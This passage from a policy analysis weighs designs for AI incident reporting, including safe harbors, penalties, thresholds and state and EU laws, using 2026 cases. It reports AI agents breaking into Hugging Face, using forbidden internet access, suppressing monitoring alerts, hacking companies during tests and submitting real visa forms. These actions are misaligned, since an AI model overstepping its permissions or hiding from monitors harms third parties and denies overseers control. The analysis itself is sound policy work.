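Kolt and colleagues want the same reports to serve both purposes. Judging by the nine industries, it may be better to send reports of near misses to a body that has no power to punish and reports of serious harms to a regulator. CAISI's lack of legal powers would then be an advantage in collecting near-miss reports. But developers might not trust a centre with an informal channel to the White House to keep their reports from officials who have power over them.

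Wei and Heim chose their examples to illustrate different designs, focused on the United States and did not measure whether combined systems perform worse. Their finding is a good reason to start with separate systems, but it doesn't prove that a combined system must fail.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed a broader arrangement a month before the Kolt paper appeared. It recommended three reporting channels under common national standards. The law would require companies to report certain incidents, companies could volunteer others, and members of the public could report harms. Each channel would cover gaps in the others. Voluntary reporting in healthcare had produced few reports, a legal duty misses incidents outside its scope, and the public sees only some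 of what goes wrong. An independent agency would investigate the most serious cases, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for transport accidents, perhaps with help from automatic records like those from an aircraft's flight recorder.

Dixon and Frase's plan would have helped in July 2026. Hugging Face, as a victim, could have reported the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and investigators would not have needed OpenAI's invitation. But Dixon and Frase define an AI incident as an event in which someone suffers harm, so the agents' forbidden internet access in May might not have counted, and no outsider was in a position to report it. Their plan therefore still needs a protected channel for reporting near misses inside companies, which is what Kolt and colleagues focus on.

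More reporting channels also mean more paperwork. Wei and Heim report that 22 US federal agencies had created at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. They cite the Coast Guard's National Response Center as a simpler model. It is a single point of contact for reports of incidents ranging from oil spills to railway accidents, and it passes each report to the right agency.

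## Reporting by law, with liability protection and penalties

A voluntary scheme cannot shield developers from lawsuits or punish those that fail to report. Kolt and colleagues propose three more mechanisms for reporting under a law: a safe harbor, funding for the agencies that receive reports, and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with approved auditors to help detect it. They describe each in only a few sentences and leave most of the hard choices to whoever drafts the law.

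### What a safe harbor would protect

A safe harbor could prevent a report from being used as evidence against the company that filed it. Alternatively, it could reduce or remove the punishment for the conduct reported, such as a break-in. Kolt and colleagues want to protect companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". That wording fits the first kind of protection better, since the harm a model causes doesn't arise from reporting it.

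The proposal cites safe harbors in environmental and financial regulation as precedents but doesn't say which ones. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly and fixes it can avoid much of the fine. That policy reduces the penalty for the violation itself, whereas banks that report suspicious transactions are protected from lawsuits over the report. The Federal Aviation Administration offers both kinds of protection. It waives most penalties for unintentional violations and may not use a pilot's report to NASA in an enforcement action.

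California's case against OpenAI shows why the difference matters. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's business practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

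The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that the attack was foreseeable. Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI, including its admission to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times and its disclosure in October that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts.

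If OpenAI had made those disclosures under a safe harbor that protected only reports, California could not have used them. It could still have sued over the break-in with evidence from Hugging Face, METR and its own subpoenas. A safe harbor that excused the conduct could have ended much of the case, and perhaps any claim by Hugging Face too.

OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports. Other developers may conclude from the lawsuit that they should publish less. But the state also complains of secrecy, saying that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

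A law would also have to specify whether investigators can use evidence they find by following up a report. The report would offer little protection if they could use everything it led them to, but if they could use none of it, a company could report early to put its worst evidence out of reach. One compromise would be to protect the report itself but let investigators subpoena the original logs, which exist whether or not the company reports.

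It is uncertain how much protection developers need. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) argues that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack someone. The main US hacking law requires intentional access, and an agent acting alone leaves no obvious culprit. However, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) notes that prosecutors could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. If the legal risk is small, a safe harbor would attract few extra reports, but a win for California would make a safe harbor much more valuable.

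### Penalties for misreporting

Kolt and colleagues expect sanctions to make developers set up proper internal reporting processes. Punishing deliberate falsehoods is easy to justify, but punishing negligence is harder because early reports are often wrong. For example, OpenAI's first explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face was mistaken. A company facing a fine for such a mistake would have a reason to delay reporting until it was certain.

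Delayed reporting is already a problem without such fines. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government after discovering that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

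The Frontier Model Forum also warns that reports will be premature and unreliable if the deadline assumes that the analysis is complete. A better rule would allow honest errors in a first report but penalize developers who fail to correct them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to this, as it calls for an initial report, regular updates and a final report. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith.

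Auditors could catch some misreporting if the records survive. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit might reveal that a company hid an incident, but usually too late to contain the damage. Kolt and colleagues also don't say who would pay the auditors. An auditor that depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, even if a regulator has approved it.

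### Money and staff for the agencies

Under the 2024 proposal, agencies would use their funding to protect, analyse and respond to reports. They could also help developers prepare the reports, which would matter most to smaller companies. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond, and recommends developing reporting requirements and response capacity together.

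The federal government has produced guidance, but who would handle the reports is less clear. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), where "SI" means super intelligence, describes a May workshop with more than 400 participants and lists updating NIST's incident-response guidelines as future work. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents, Hoefer reports. But CISA, the main civilian cybersecurity agency, was absent from the White House's new AI task force, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

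Expertise is scarce too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists how to sort incoming incident information among the choices California must make early. One of its authors has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, another went to Anthropic, and one of its advisers went to OpenAI.

### The state and EU laws

Merken and Scarcella found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. The rules aimed at frontier developers come from the states and the EU.

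| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Essentially the same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights |
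| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" in the Act; two to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

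California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. New York's office must also publish annual reports. EU officials must protect trade secrets in what developers send them. The code calls for developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary.

None of these laws requires developers to send their reports to competitors or outside experts, so they cover only the part of the 2024 proposal about reporting to government. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California and $600 million in the EU. A large developer could easily accept the California fine to keep an embarrassing incident quiet, although an investigation would hurt it in other ways.

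### Whether 10^26 operations is still the right threshold

The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden's 2023 order used. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less, including some that had advanced the frontier. California's reporting duty applies to incidents involving models above the threshold, so a model below it could cause a serious incident that Anthropic had no duty to report there.

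This depends partly on how one counts computing power. SB 53 includes the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Kaplan's figures may not match that method exactly. But if they are even roughly comparable, the threshold now excludes some of the models it was meant to cover.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can add other models because of their capabilities or reach. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's rules but not California's. Lowering the American threshold would help for a while, but as training becomes more efficient, capable models would eventually fall below the new threshold too. A rule that also covered any model that matched those above the threshold on capability tests would last longer, but it would lead to disputes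 about the tests. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

### How the laws handled the Hugging Face incident

California officials said the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, and the definition supports that conclusion. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

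According to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout so far has clearly met California's definition. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, so their 72-hour deadline would probably not have led to a report either.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes it, because it caused none of the listed harms. Under Commission guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding. The code, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the attack counted as one, the deadline was 25 July 2026, five days after OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

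The Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August, so a penalty for a late report in July looks unlikely. But the EU at least received a report and had someone ready to question it. It is hard to tell from one case how much of this was due to the law, since OpenAI may have reported partly to keep the regulator's goodwill.

### Whether near misses should be mandatory

In its September 2026 brief, GovAI makes seven recommendations for changing the state and EU rules. Kolt and colleagues had already proposed some of them.

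| GovAI's recommendation | The 2024 proposal |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | Includes near misses, under a voluntary scheme or a law |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Includes test results, but no explicit rule for incidents during internal use |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Experts receive reports; auditors look for misreporting |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its source | Not covered |
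| Specify what data developers must preserve | Asks for incident records, without a rule on keeping the underlying data |
| Pilot safe harbors for early, candid reports | Proposes safe harbors |
| Require plans to fix failures, check on them and share the lessons | Shares the lessons, but has no follow-up checks |

The two did not reach their agreement fully independently, because two of the 2024 paper's authors worked at GovAI. The additions mostly concern what happens after an incident, and the Hugging Face case supports them. Better tracing might have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible.

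In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues instead that voluntary channels usually suit near misses better than formal incident reports do. It says a broad reporting duty would discourage voluntary sharing and make important reports harder to find among trivial ones.

The worry about volume is reasonable, given OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control in testing. But voluntary disclosure worked badly in 2026. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Reuters reported that developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them (*Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026). The Forum's members may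 still have warned each other privately before the public was told. A legal duty would not prevent every delay, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

Much of this disagreement comes from where the law draws the line between an incident and a near miss. The Hugging Face break-in was an incident in the ordinary sense, since agents entered another company's systems and used stolen credentials. It fell below California's threshold because the threshold is so high. Lawmakers could require a prompt report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, the kind of concrete trigger the Forum asks for. Developers could record events that stay inside their own systems in a log sent to the agency every few months. The agents' forbidden internet access in May might have appeared in such a log, although the log could easily have arrived after the attack.

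### Federal demands without a federal law

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed visa applications that a model had submitted in May and August. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

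The episode led the White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to demand immediate disclosure. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it named no penalty. Reuters describes the task force as a group of advisers, and it is hard to see what legal power it would have to punish a developer that stayed silent. Merken and Scarcella mention a bill in Congress that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight, but it is not yet law.

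In November, the task force instead urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. Accounts differ on which companies it meant. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, says the flexibility is for AI companies. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says it is for companies affected by AI-driven attacks.

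Reuters supports the second version. It cites an administration statement that officials at the task force's 12 November meeting discussed how providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. They discussed reporting standards for AI developers separately. The new protection would therefore probably cover victims, such as a bank that disclosed a break-in by an AI agent, but not the agent's developer.

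Even if the relief covered developers, it would differ from the safe harbor that Kolt and colleagues seem to have in mind. It would excuse some conduct, such as failing to meet cybersecurity standards, but wouldn't necessarily stop others from using the report. The relief is also only advice to federal agencies, so states and private plaintiffs could still sue. California sued OpenAI four days after the meeting.

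The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closer to protecting the report, because it gives companies legal protection when they share information about digital threats with one another and with the government. Reuters reported in November that the act was due to expire in December 2026.
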